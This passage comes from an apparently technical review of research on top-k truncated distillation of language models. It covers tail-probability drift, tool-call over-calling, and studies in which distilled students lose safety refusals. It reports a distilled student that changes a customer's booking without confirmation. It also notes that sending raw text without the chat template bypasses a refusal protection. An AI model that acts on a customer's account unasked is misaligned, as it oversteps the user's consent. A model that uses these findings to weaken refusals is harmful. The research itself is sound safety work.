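This helps to explain an experiment by Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on its own mathematical reasoning with a truncated reverse KL. Without rescaling, training was unstable and final scores were much lower. They concluded that rescaling closes a loophole by redistributing any probability that leaks into the tail back over the kept tokens. Khanbayov and Kurban accept the result but reject this explanation. Rescaling removes the student's reward for moving probability into the tail but doesn't penalize it for doing so. The redistribution happens only inside the loss calculation, and the student still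 samples from its unrescaled probabilities.

Liu and colleagues kept the student's top ten tokens as well as the teacher's. This gives some protection that the proof does not cover, because a tail token enters the loss if its probability grows enough to reach the student's top ten. When Khanbayov and Kurban compared the two rules, the student's tail mass ended 0.200 away from the teacher's with the combined set and 0.327 away with the teacher's top ten alone.

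| Truncated loss | Tail mass of a student that minimizes it |
|---|---|
| Forward KL, student not rescaled | 0 |
| Reverse KL, neither model rescaled | 0.63 or more |
| Forward or reverse KL, both models rescaled | any value |
| Forward or reverse KL, with one extra category for the whole tail | the teacher's, $m$ |

The last row is the ghost token, which *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) calls a tail bucket. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) uses it with a teacher's top 20 tokens. The ghost token needs no extra storage, since the team can compute $m$ from the kept probabilities.

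The renormalized loss does not act on a refusing token outside the head, whereas the unrenormalized forward KL does. A student that learned to refuse in earlier training might therefore continue to do so, while one that did not would learn nothing about refusing from the teacher. Even when the refusing and complying tokens are both in the head, they can lose probability to the tail.

### How far the tail drifted

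Khanbayov and Kurban measured the drift by distilling Llama-3.1-8B into Llama-3.2-1B with $k=256$. They compared the renormalized loss with the full KL divergence over 500 training steps, about a million tokens, with six random seeds. The teacher's average tail mass was 0.0216, and the student's started at 0.0496. With the full KL divergence, the student's tail mass fell slightly, to 0.0471, and had levelled off by the end. With the renormalized loss, it rose to 0.0784 and was still rising.

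These runs used the distillation loss alone. Most recipes for stored teacher outputs add ordinary cross-entropy, which trains the student to give a high probability to the token that comes next in the text. Cross-entropy covers the whole vocabulary, so it constrains the tail, but it uses the text rather than the teacher's probabilities. With equal weight on the two losses, the tail mass ended at 0.0542 under truncation and 0.0468 under full distillation. The gap shrank about fourfold, from 0.0313 to 0.0074, but the truncated student still ended further from its teacher than it began. Its expected calibration error was 1.9%, against 1.3% for the fully distilled student.

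Larger heads also reduced the drift. Without cross-entropy, the final difference between the student's and the teacher's tail mass was 0.279 at $k=16$, 0.057 at $k=256$ and 0.0046 at $k=4096$. Part of this decline is automatic, because a larger head leaves less probability outside it.

The tokens that gained most were short fragments that begin many English words, such as "re", "pre", "un" and "de", and common words such as "first" and "work". They are likely enough to matter at many positions but seldom rank near the top. Rare tokens, punctuation and other scripts were not among the main gainers. None of this points to a loss of refusals or warnings in particular. The more direct risk is that the student will produce slightly wrong words more often in general.

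The largest effect came from on-policy distillation. Khanbayov and Kurban had Qwen3-0.6B generate text and trained it on that text to match a teacher, Qwen3-8B, using forward KL divergence without cross-entropy. They computed the divergence over either the teacher's top 100 tokens or its full distribution. They then split positions by the teacher's entropy, which is high when the teacher spreads its probability over many tokens.

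| Positions | KL from teacher, top 100 | KL from teacher, full distribution | Increase from truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low entropy | 0.45 | 0.42 | 8% |
| High entropy | 4.03 | 0.59 | 578% |

A divergence of 4.03 nats means that, on a geometric average over the teacher's choices, the student gives a token about 1/56 of the probability the teacher gives it. At 0.59 nats, the student gives it a little over half. Choosing the kept tokens from the student's distribution lowered the high-entropy divergence only to 3.52 nats.

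A standard refusal opens at a low-entropy position, so the 8% increase is the better guide to these refusals. Hedges can be worded in many ways and may fall at high-entropy positions more often, but Khanbayov and Kurban tested neither refusals nor hedges.

Long replies may be more exposed to this drift than the replies in these runs, where the student generated only 256 tokens. Liu and colleagues had a 1.5-billion-parameter student begin solutions to competition mathematics problems and a 32-billion-parameter teacher finish them. The longer the student's part, the less probability the teacher gave its top token. On their fitted curve, the teacher's accuracy fell from about 75% after a short opening to about 41% after a very long one. If the teacher's distribution flattens as the student writes, more of its probability falls outside the top $k$ tokens for any fixed $k$.

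### Where truncation cost little

When the training text was fixed in advance, using a larger student reduced divergence from the teacher far more than raising $k$ did. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher and 64 stored tokens, the KL divergence on held-out text was 0.43 for a 1.7-billion-parameter student and 0.83 for a 0.6-billion-parameter one. Raising $k$ from 64 to 1,024 lowered the smaller student's divergence only to 0.73.

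Khanbayov and Kurban also compared the top 1,024 tokens with the full distribution for five pairs of models. They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss on held-out text. Lower perplexity is better.

| Teacher and student | Teacher's median probability outside its top 1,024 | Perplexity, top 1,024 | Perplexity, full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B to 1.7B | 0.04% | 13.747 | 13.885 |
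| Qwen3 1.7B to 0.6B | 0.06% | 18.336 | 18.615 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B to 360M | 0.20% | 12.569 | 12.558 |
| Llama 3.2 3B to 1B | 0.24% | 11.718 | 11.680 |
| Gemma 3 4B to 1B | 1.21% | 15.417 | 14.275 |

Truncated distillation did better than full distillation with both Qwen3 teachers. Faulty storage was not the cause, because perplexity was nearly the same when the teacher computed its full distribution during training as when the distribution was stored. Full distillation had a large advantage only with Gemma, which leaves the most probability outside its top 1,024 tokens. That fits the theory, since the missing term grows with the tail masses, but it does not explain why full distillation did worse on Qwen3. The harm from truncation was clearer at a smaller $k$. For Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity was 12.150 with the top 256 tokens and 11.656 with the full distribution.

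Two predictions that Khanbayov and Kurban recorded in advance failed. The first was that, in a long run, the gradient of the renormalized loss would shrink to zero while the full gradient levelled off above it. Over 5,000 steps, the renormalized gradient stalled at about 0.134 and the full gradient kept rising, from 0.152 to 0.173. The student therefore never reached an optimum where the missing term would be the only error left. The second failed prediction was meant to explain why earlier studies of truncation disagree.

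### Why the published results disagree

In *BiLD*, one of the studies that favor truncation, Li, Zhou and Song (2024) treat the tail as noise. They distilled models on 13 language tasks, such as answering yes-or-no questions and choosing the right ending for a story. Their loss, also called BiLD, compares the differences between scores within the teacher's top 8 tokens, and does the same within the student's top 8. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

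| Teacher and student | Full KL | Top-1,024 KL | BiLD, top 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 7B to 3B | 71.21 | 70.57 | 71.85 |
| BLOOM 7B to 1B | 67.82 | 67.97 | 68.92 |
| Qwen1.5 4B to 1.8B | 73.98 | 74.36 | 75.07 |
| Qwen1.5 4B to 0.5B | 67.16 | 69.19 | 70.68 |

The temperature in these experiments may account for much of the noise. Li and colleagues set it to 3 for every loss, which replaces each ratio between two probabilities with its cube root. Suppose that 150,000 tail tokens are each a billion times less likely than the top token. At a temperature of 1, their combined probability is 0.015% of the top token's. At 3, each is only a thousand times less likely, and their combined probability is 150 times the top token's. The full KL divergence then mostly compares tokens that both models would almost never produce. The accuracy scores also depend on the head of the distribution, because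 the tasks have short, fixed answers. Li and colleagues list the loss of knowledge in the tail as a limitation.

Peng, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models*, found little difference between cutoffs when they used a 9-billion-parameter teacher to pre-train a 1.9-billion-parameter student on 100 billion tokens. They kept the most likely tokens up to a total probability of 0.95, then at most the top 100 of those, which took 15 terabytes to store. Varying the two limits gave benchmark averages between 38.1 and 39.6, including 38.4 when they kept only the top token ($k=1$). A student trained without a teacher averaged 37.7.

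This experiment could not have shown how much truncation harmed the students, because none was trained on the full distribution, which would have taken 58.6 petabytes to store. The scores were also noisy. On MMLU, a four-choice exam where guessing gives 25%, the students scored 28.8 at $k=10$, 26.3 at $k=20$, 33.2 at $k=50$ and 27.8 at $k=100$. Before testing, Peng and colleagues trained every student further on 10 billion tokens of instruction data with ordinary cross-entropy, which may have repaired some of the damage to the tail.

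*Distillation Scaling Laws* included the comparison that Peng and colleagues lacked, measured loss over the whole vocabulary, and found the increase of 0.11 nats at $k=128$. Giving ordinary cross-entropy 30% of the weight brought the loss within 0.01 nats of full distillation, so a team can easily remove most of the increase. At the extreme of $k=1$, the students were overconfident, and longer training made their calibration worse, while it improved the calibration of students that learned from the full distribution.

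Both pre-training studies rescaled the teacher's probabilities but not the student's. The gradient for a tail token is then $p_v$, which pushes the tail down, as in the Samsung experiments. The two studies are therefore evidence about overconfidence, and the proof about free drift does not apply to them. A team that reports "renormalizing" may mean rescaling only the teacher, which trains the student to shrink its tail, or rescaling both, which leaves the tail untrained.

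Khanbayov and Kurban guessed that truncation helps where the teacher ranks its tail tokens inconsistently from one text to another. They measured this consistency in three settings, including a stand-in for the one in *BiLD*, and predicted that the best $k$ would be smaller where consistency was lower. In all three, the student's divergence from the teacher kept falling as $k$ rose to 4,096, the largest value they tried, though the gains beyond 1,024 were at most 0.85%.

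Much of the dispute seems to come from teams measuring different things. Truncation looks harmless in tests of the student's most probable answer to a benchmark question, but harmful in tests of its full distribution or calibration. A student's refusal rate under sampling depends on its token probabilities, not only on which token ranks first, so benchmark accuracy is a weaker guide to it than the other two measures.

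### Storing the hidden state instead

A top-k list could in principle reveal the teacher's whole distribution, since the teacher also computes its scores from a hidden state of $d$ numbers. The rescaled probabilities of $k$ tokens give $k-1$ equations for those $d$ unknowns, so exact recovery takes $d+1$ tokens, or 4,097 for Qwen3-8B. Khanbayov and Kurban confirmed that $d+1$ tokens were enough for seven teachers. The values of $k$ they collected from published work were 14 to 512 times too small. With 256 tokens from Qwen3-1.7B, their reconstruction was typically 0.485 nats from the true distribution. The $d+1$ requirement applies to each position separately, and a student can still learn a lot about its teacher from many incomplete lists.

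Storing the hidden state avoids the problem. The state takes two bytes for each of its $d$ numbers, while a top-k list takes six bytes for each of its $k$ tokens, so the state is smaller only when $d$ is less than $3k$. Storing the state at one byte per number halves its size, and in a test on Qwen3-1.7B this added only 0.0002 nats of error.

This works only if the team rebuilds the teacher's scores from the stored state. When Khanbayov and Kurban trained students to reproduce the hidden state itself, the training loss fell, but perplexity ended at 684.7 for one pair of models and above 55,000 for the other four.

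The Chinese company DeepSeek uses this method for its large models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), storing full scores from all the teachers was impractical even on disk, so the training system stores each teacher's last hidden states and rebuilds the scores when needed. It sorts the training samples by teacher so that each teacher's last layer is loaded only once per batch, then computes the exact KL divergence. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek uses the full vocabulary because single-token estimates, though they take less compute, can make the gradient noisy and training unstable. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the same full-vocabulary training with more than 40 teachers.

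A developer that owns its teacher can therefore avoid some of the drawbacks of truncation by training the student on the teacher's full distribution. But full supervision is not automatically safer. Khanbayov and Kurban note that it copies the teacher's tail more faithfully, which helps calibration but does harm if the tail contains harmful content.

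## A decision lost while 99.99% of the probability is kept: tool calls

In *When Top-K Misses the Decision*, Shen, Chen and Mao (2026) trained a student on a teacher's top 32 tokens, which held 99.99% of the probability but almost never included the token that the student was using too often. Their result is a counterexample to the usual defense of truncating a teacher's distribution, which is that so much of the probability is kept. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), for example, argues that the error is at most the tiny tail mass, so the top tokens preserve the teacher's supervision "almost losslessly".

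A tool call is structured text that makes a surrounding program do something, such as change a delivery address. The student, Qwen3.5-9B, starts every tool call with the same special token, so whether it acts or replies in words depends on that one token.

The student had two teachers, both trained from the same starting model. One learned only from examples where the right continuation was a tool call, and the other only from examples where it was a reply in words. During distillation, the tool teacher supervised about 15,400 examples and the response teacher about 15,200, most of them with text the student wrote. The loss compared the student's and teacher's probabilities on the teacher's top 32 tokens, after rescaling both.

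Distillation raised the share of required tool calls that the student made, from 68.5% to 91.5%. It also raised over-calling, the share of cases needing a reply in which the student called a tool instead, from 7.2% to 14.2%. In one test, a customer asked to add a checked bag, believing it was free. The student should have explained the baggage allowance and asked for confirmation, but it called the tool that changes the booking. Shen and colleagues used greedy decoding in these tests, so over-calling was a fault in the student's most probable output, which tail drift often leaves unchanged.

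### Why a probability near zero is a correction

If the teacher gives the tool-call token almost no probability and the student gives it 0.09, the gradient of the full KL divergence with respect to the token's score ($p_v-q_v$, student minus teacher) is about 0.09, so training lowers the score. If the student also gives the token almost no probability, the gradient is close to zero.

Shen and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two, $a=(p+q)/2$:

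$$\mathrm{JS}(q,p)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,a)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,a)$$

For a token with a teacher probability of practically zero, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{JS}}{\partial z_v}=\frac{p_v}{2}\bigl(\ln 2-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,a)\bigr)$$

This gradient is positive whenever the two distributions overlap, so training lowers the score here too. A student that gives the tool-call token a probability of 0.093 and otherwise matches its teacher would get a gradient of about 0.031. This requires the loss to cover the token, because a loss rescaled over the head gives no gradient to tokens outside it.

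Keeping 99.99% of the teacher's probability makes the teacher's tail mass, $m$, small, but it doesn't limit the student's tail mass, $m'$. With the full KL divergence, the gradients on the tail tokens add up to $m'-m$, which can be large even when $m$ is small. If the student puts 9% of its probability on an omitted token, for example, $m'$ is at least 9%. The training program can calculate $m'$ from the student's full distribution, which it already has.

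Copying a teacher's low probability for a token does not always improve the student. In the models studied in *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026), the teacher and the student used different tokens to mark the end of a reply. Distillation therefore lowered the probability of the student's end token, and the student's replies kept getting longer.

### The missing token

Shen and colleagues checked the first reply position on 500 prompts that called for an answer in words. The response teacher gave the tool-call token an average probability of $6.14\times10^{-8}$ and a median rank of about 236. The table shows how often each set of kept tokens included the tool-call token, and how strongly each set would have lowered that token's score in the distilled students.

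| Tokens kept | Teacher's probability kept | Prompts where the tool-call token is kept | Average downward push on its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's top 32 | 99.990% | 0.4% | 0.000002 |
| Teacher's top 128 | 99.998% | 22.6% | 0.0092 |
| Teacher's top 256 | 99.999% | 52.2% | 0.0218 |
| Teacher's top 32 and student's top 32 | 99.991% | 100% | 0.0407 |
| Whole vocabulary | 100% | 100% | 0.0407 |

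On 500 prompts that required a tool call, the tool teacher ranked the token first every time. Truncation also weakened this teacher's upward push on the token, from 0.0202 to 0.0012, probably because most of the student's alternative openings were outside the teacher's top 32. But the downward push almost disappeared, so the direct training signal on the token was almost entirely upward.

To test how much depends on the opening, Shen and colleagues forced the student to start either a tool call or a reply on the same prompts, then let it continue. On the tool teacher's prompts, the student's average divergence from that teacher was 27 times as high with a forced reply as with a forced call. On the response teacher's prompts, the student's divergence from that teacher was 2.7 times as high with a forced call as with a forced reply. The gap appeared only after the forced token.

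### Putting the token back

Shen and colleagues repeated the training with the missing token restored to test whether its absence caused the over-calling, which the audit alone cannot show. Whenever the response teacher's top 32 tokens omitted the token, they added it with the teacher's exact score. One version did this only at the first position of the reply, and another did it at every position. They ran each version with three random seeds.

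Restoring only the first position cut calls at the very start of a reply from 13.4% to 3.1% of the cases that needed a text reply instead of a call. But calls that the student made after writing some words rose from 0.8% to 10.4%, so over-calling barely changed. Restoring every position kept the early calls at 3.1% and cut the delayed ones to 0.7%.

The table compares these students with several controls. The last column shows the share of 800 multi-turn tasks that the student completed without any error. This is a strict test, and all the scores were low.

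| Training | Over-calling | Required calls made | Multi-turn tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's top 32 | 14.2% | 91.5% | 7.0% |
| Token restored at first position | 13.5% | 91.5% | 5.8% |
| Token restored at all positions | 3.7% | 79.1% | 3.4% |
| Placebo token at all positions | 13.3% | 90.4% | 4.9% |
| Same gradient sent to another token | 11.7% | 86.9% | 5.2% |
| Direct penalty on the tool-call token | 12.9% | 90.4% | 5.0% |
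| Teacher's and student's top 32 | 7.4% | 87.0% | 4.1% |

When the token was restored everywhere, the student made 12.4 percentage points fewer of the required calls than when it was restored only at the first position. This may be because restoring it everywhere brought back the response teacher's downward push in full but left the tool teacher's upward push at about 6% of full strength.

Restoration also did little to improve the student's judgment about when to call. It mainly made the student more reluctant to call at all. Shen and colleagues compared random pairs of prompts, one that needed a call and one that did not. The student gave the token a higher first-position probability on the prompt that needed a call in 96.9% of pairs before restoration and 97.3% after.

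An operator can get some of this effect without retraining by lowering the tool-call token's score by 0.25 to 0.65 at the start of a reply. This reduced wrong first tokens from 14.5% to 11.2%, but it also reduced correct first tokens on prompts that needed a call from 91.7% to 89.2%.

### What the controls rule out

The placebo was another token with nearly the same teacher probability as the tool-call token. Adding it hardly changed over-calling, so a longer list of tokens cannot explain the effect of restoring the tool-call token. However, the placebo does not show that the tool-call token differs from other tokens to which the student assigns too much probability. Shen and colleagues did not match the two tokens' student probabilities, and a placebo with a very low student probability would have received almost no gradient.

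Another control kept the size of the tool-call token's gradient but applied it to a different token's score. Over-calling stayed at 11.7%, which suggests that the choice of token matters. But this rate is hard to interpret because the training damaged the student more broadly, lowering its average score on When2Call, a multiple-choice test about when to use tools, from 65.6% to 26.7%. The direct penalty was tested at only one untuned setting, and a stronger one might have worked better.

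Shen and colleagues did not train a student on the response teacher's full distribution, which would have been the most useful comparison. Their experiments are good evidence that the omitted token contributed to over-calling, but they do not measure how much over-calling would remain without truncation.

### Keeping the student's likely tokens too

Restoring a token by hand works only if the team knows which one matters. Shen and colleagues also tried combining the teacher's top 32 tokens with the student's top 32. The combined set includes every token to which the student gives a probability above 1/33, because 33 tokens cannot all have that much. The two lists overlapped heavily, so the combined set averaged only 39 tokens, and each training step took 16% longer.

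The union roughly halved over-calling and lowered required calls by 4.4 points. The size of the drop in over-calling is uncertain because there were only three seeds, and its 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 13.5 points. The union also improved the student's ability to separate the two kinds of prompt to 97.6%, a larger improvement than restoration produced.

The best choice depends on how bad an unnecessary call is compared with a missed one. If they are equally bad, the union has the lowest average error, at 10.2%, compared with 11.4% for the ordinary student and 12.3% for all-position restoration. If an unnecessary call is four times as bad, as it might be for an irreversible action, all-position restoration has the lowest weighted average, at 7.2%, compared with 8.5% for the union and 13.1% for the ordinary student.

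*Data-Efficient On-Policy Distillation for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) had already used the union to train speech recognition models. Keeping only the student's top tokens would also have covered the overrated tool call. But as *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out, training then never directly raises the probability of a token that the teacher prefers if the student ranks it too low to be kept. For example, if a student had almost stopped refusing, training would not directly raise the probability of a refusing token outside its top 32.

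A live teacher can score any token the student proposes, but a stored list only has scores for the tokens in it. To train coding agents in *SWE-OPD*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) stored the teacher's top 1,024 tokens and gave any missing token the probability of the 1,024th. A missing token's true probability cannot be higher than that, so when the student gives such a token far too much probability, this estimate still provides most of the correction.

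The ghost token, an extra category for the whole tail, should also work here, although Shen and colleagues did not test it. Suppose the tail mass is 0.0001 for the teacher and 0.094 for the student, with 0.093 of the student's on the tool-call token. That token then gets a gradient of 0.0929, almost the same as with the full KL divergence. The unrenormalized forward KL would also push the token's probability down strongly, although it causes overconfidence. Leaving the token out is therefore most harmful when a team rescales both models' probabilities and doesn't otherwise account for the tail.

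He and colleagues also showed that good coverage and a falling loss can be misleading. They computed a reverse KL loss over the student's top 128 tokens without fully rescaling the probabilities. With a Qwen student, those tokens held 99.97% of the teacher's probability, and the share of problems the student solved on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro rose from 35.9% to 39.4%. With the larger GLM-4.5-Air as the student, the same type of loss kept falling while the model's output collapsed into repetition. He and colleagues suspect that the loss pushed probability into the unscored tail, but they did not remove that push to test the explanation.

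### The same gap in Llama

Shen and colleagues repeated part of the study with Llama-3.1-8B, which writes tool calls in JSON. Each call opens with an ordinary token, a brace followed by a quotation mark. On 500 prompts, the response teacher's top 32 tokens held 99.977% of its probability, but neither they nor its top 256 ever included this token. The token's median rank was about 106,000, so no practical value of $k$ would have kept it.

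Training on the union cut the Llama student's over-calling from 28.8% to 11.1%, but required calls also fell, from 97.3% to 91.2%. Shen and colleagues did not repeat the restoration and placebo experiments on Llama, so these results confirm that the token goes missing and that the union helps, but give weaker evidence about the cause.

### From tool calls to refusals

In a refusal, as in a tool call, an early token can determine the rest of the reply. The resemblance is closest in *Refusal Tokens* (2024), in which Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B to begin each refusal with one special marker and every other reply with another. An operator could then make the model refuse more or less often by changing the probability at which it generated the refusal marker. A team distilling such a model could store both markers at every position, as Ghita and Desai did with the tags around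 a model's reasoning.

Most models have no such marker. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses eight tokens as signs of refusal, including "I", "Sorry" and "cannot", and eight as signs of compliance, including "Sure", "Here" and "First". These signs are imperfect, since "I" can also begin a helpful answer.

The tool-call result suggests how a student could comply too often even when its teacher almost always refuses. Suppose the student begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" 10% of the time, and the teacher does so one time in ten million. The teacher's 32 most likely tokens will include the usual refusing tokens but perhaps not "Sure". If "Sure" is left out and both models' probabilities are rescaled over those 32 tokens, the loss can be zero while the student still complies in 10% of replies. To correct the student, the loss has to cover the complying token as well as the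 refusing one. Compliant replies can start in many ways, so the top 32 might include some of their openings and miss others.

The response teacher's extreme confidence may come partly from its training, which contained no tool calls. A single teacher trained on both behaviors might give the tool-call token more probability and keep it in the top 32 more often. The setup is still realistic, because He and colleagues note that companies use on-policy distillation to combine several specialized teachers. If one teacher handled harmful requests and another handled everything else, truncation could remove the first teacher's training signal against compliant openings while keeping the second teacher's signal toward them.

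The experiments contained no harmful requests, but two of the tests come closer to measuring refusal. In one, none of the available tools suited the request, so the student should not have called any. The ordinary distilled student called none in 78.2% of cases and the union student in 86.5%. In the other, part of When2Call, the right choice was to say that the model could not answer. The starting model chose this in 68.1% of cases, the ordinary distilled student in 51.2% and the union student in 58.0%. Keeping the student's likely tokens seems to recover some restraint even outside the kind of customer-service conversations used in training.

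Other research shows that refusing in words and holding back from a tool call are partly separate behaviors. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open models harmful requests along with a tool for fetching a web page. The models also wrote a refusal in 33.6% of the turns where they called the tool. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared matched requests with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available.

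Both teams also looked for a shared internal cause. Gupta and colleagues identified an activation pattern associated with refusal and found that it was weaker before unsafe calls. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented 13% to 90% of those calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from using a tool at all. Nawal and colleagues trained their seven models on written refusals alone. In three of them, this training cut tool calls on harmful requests by 20 to 62 points and left harmless tool use nearly intact. In the other four, it also disrupted harmless tool use, so its effect on harmful calls was hard to judge.

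A student model could therefore keep its written refusals after distillation and still become too ready to call tools. Testing only the text of its replies would not reveal the change.

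## Refusals in distilled students

Students often refuse fewer harmful requests after distillation, even when they learn from the teacher's full distribution. In some cases, training on the same data without a teacher reduces refusals just as much. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) found both effects in students that refused most harmful requests before distillation.

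Budathoki and colleagues trained three students, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 3B, each with a larger teacher from its own family. The training data was 11,435 harmless instructions with human-written answers from the Dolly dataset. Half of the loss was the forward KL divergence from the teacher's full distribution, and the other half was cross-entropy on the written answers. As a control, they fine-tuned the same students on the written answers alone. They also varied whether the training text used the chat template, the special tokens that mark the user's and the model's turns.

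The table shows compliance, the percentage of harmful requests that a student fulfilled, as judged by another model. SORRY-Bench and HarmBench are standard collections of such requests.

| Student and test | Before training | Written answers only, chat template | Distilled, chat template | Distilled, no template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 | 27.4 |
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 | 29.8 |
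| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 | 19.2 |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 | 14.3 |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 | 17.8 |

For Qwen on both tests and Gemma on SORRY-Bench, training on the written answers alone did slightly more harm than distillation, so the teacher's probabilities cannot be the main cause in those cases. Distillation did more harm for Llama and Gemma on HarmBench. The teachers may have lost some refusals before distillation, because the appendix lists them as fine-tuned models. When Budathoki and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B with the chat template, its compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 12.1% to 46.4%. A student that copied such a teacher more closely would become less safe.

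These results show why a loss of refusals after distillation is not enough evidence that cutting off the tail caused it. All the training prompts were harmless, so no position in the training text called for a refusal. Even the teacher's full distribution over answers to a cooking question may contain very little information about how it would answer a request for a weapon. Training also changes weights that the student uses when it refuses. To attribute the loss to truncation, researchers would have to show that students keep more refusals when they see more of the distribution, with everything else unchanged.

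### The format of the training text

Training with the chat template greatly increased compliance, and the effect did not depend on the exact loss. With reverse KL, the distilled Gemma student complied with 41.3% of SORRY-Bench requests after training with the template and 18.9% without it. Using the template for half of the examples lowered compliance only partly, to 38.9% under the original loss.

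With forward KL, Gemma's compliance was 51.4% when both the student and the teacher saw the template, 18.3% when only the student did, 16.9% when only the teacher did and 19.2% when neither did. Giving the template to the student alone therefore made no real difference. This comparison suggests that the main cause is the combination of the student's and teacher's templates, although Budathoki and colleagues conclude that it is the student's template.

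Training without the chat template also seems to have moved some of the damage outside the main tests, which all used the template, as a deployed chatbot would. When Budathoki and colleagues tested the students without it, those trained without it also clearly refused less often than before training. On SORRY-Bench, compliance rose from 19.9% before training to 41.0% for Gemma, from 35.2% to 50.6% for Llama and from 44.9% to 57.7% for Qwen. An operator could still benefit from training without the template and deploying with it, but anyone who can send the model raw text could get around this protection.

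Measurements of the models' internal activations, again made with the chat template, agree with the main tests. Budathoki and colleagues computed a refusal direction, the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They compared this direction before and after training using cosine similarity, where 1 means no change. In Gemma, the similarity was 0.99 after training without the template and 0.53 after training with it.

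### When the training data consists of refusals

A lack of refusals in the training data could explain these losses, but students can also become less safe when the data is full of refusals. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected replies from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful or sensitive prompts in ten languages. They trained three students on the text alone, because o1-mini's interface did not provide token probabilities. They tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts, some in languages missing from the training data.

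The table gives the percentage of replies that GPT-4o judged unsafe. The teacher's own figure was 3.1%.

| Student | Before training | All teacher replies | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Gemma had the largest increase, at 16.6 points. Across runs with different random seeds, Gemma averaged 19.7% and Qwen 8.6%, both clearly worse than before training. Llama's change was not statistically significant.

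The last column shows the results after Zhang and colleagues removed the borderline replies. In these, o1-mini engaged with the request while staying safe, for example by discussing a controversial historical event or steering a role-play away from harm. Another model classified 33% of the teacher's output as borderline and 57% as simple refusals. Without the borderline replies, Llama and Qwen became safer than before training, and Gemma's increase shrank by more than half.

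A likely reason is that a borderline reply starts like an ordinary answer. A student that learns to start its replies to sensitive prompts this way may lack the teacher's ability to keep the rest of the reply safe. The filtered dataset was also smaller, so part of the improvement may have come from less training.

### Forgetting and student size

Zhang and colleagues consider forgetting the most important cause of the damage. Training on a narrow task can erase other abilities, and all three students did get worse at school-level mathematics. But this decline did not track safety. Llama's score on the GSM8K benchmark fell from 70.4% to 62.6% after training on all the replies and to 61.5% after training on simple refusals alone, yet the second kind of training made it much safer. The students might still have forgotten something specific to refusing, which a mathematics test would not detect.

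Zhang and colleagues trained these students with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights. When they trained all of Gemma's weights instead, the share of its replies that were unsafe fell only slightly, from 21.6% to 19.8%.

Student size does not explain the safety losses well. The smallest student had the largest loss, but larger models also became less safe after the same training. The share of unsafe replies rose by 8.4 points for Llama 2 13B, 6.8 points for Gemma 3 12B and 0.9 points for Qwen3 14B. The increase was large for Gemma models at both sizes and small for Qwen models, so a model's family, and perhaps how its developer trained it to refuse, may matter more than its size.

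Some of the new unsafe replies appeared because the model had become better at answering in a language, not because it had stopped refusing. Before training, 87% of Qwen3 8B's replies in Swahili were nonsense or irrelevant. After training, such replies became less common in Swahili and Javanese, neither of which was in the training data, and unsafe replies increased by a similar amount.

### Training only on benign medical answers

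In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) sent 48,000 medical questions, none of them harmful, to Meditron-7B, a medical language model, and trained Llama 3 8B on 25,000 of the answers. Meditron generated its answers by greedy decoding, the most severe form of truncation, equivalent to $k=1$.

They tested the models on 50 handwritten harmful medical requests and on 5,000 that another model had generated from harmful examples.

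| Model | Unsafe replies, 50 requests | Failures to refuse, 50 requests | Unsafe replies, 5,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B (teacher) | 66% | 14% | 48.9% |
| Llama 3 8B before training | 46% | 78% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3 8B after training | 86% | 94% | 65.3% |

The student clearly became less safe, but the loss of refusals explains only part of the change. Before training, Llama refused 22% of the 50 requests. The share of unsafe replies rose by 40 points, so at least 18 points must have come from requests it had previously answered safely. The refusal figures are also doubtful. In the table, Meditron refused 86% of requests but gave unsafe replies to 66%, so at least 52% of its replies must have been counted as both refusals and unsafe.

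Jahan and Sun argue that the student copied the medical skill of its teacher, Meditron, without its safety, but the evidence for copying is weak. On one measure of similarity in meaning, the student's answers to harmless questions were less like Meditron's than the untrained model's were (0.42 against 0.50). On another, they were only slightly more like Meditron's (0.35 against 0.32). A general effect of fine-tuning is at least as plausible an explanation.

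To separate the two, Jahan and Sun would have needed a student trained on medical answers from another source. The results with Dolly suggest that such a student would also have become less safe. Truncation to the top token could have kept occasional refusals or warnings out of Meditron's answers, but there were probably few to begin with because the questions were harmless.

### Refusals that the text did not show

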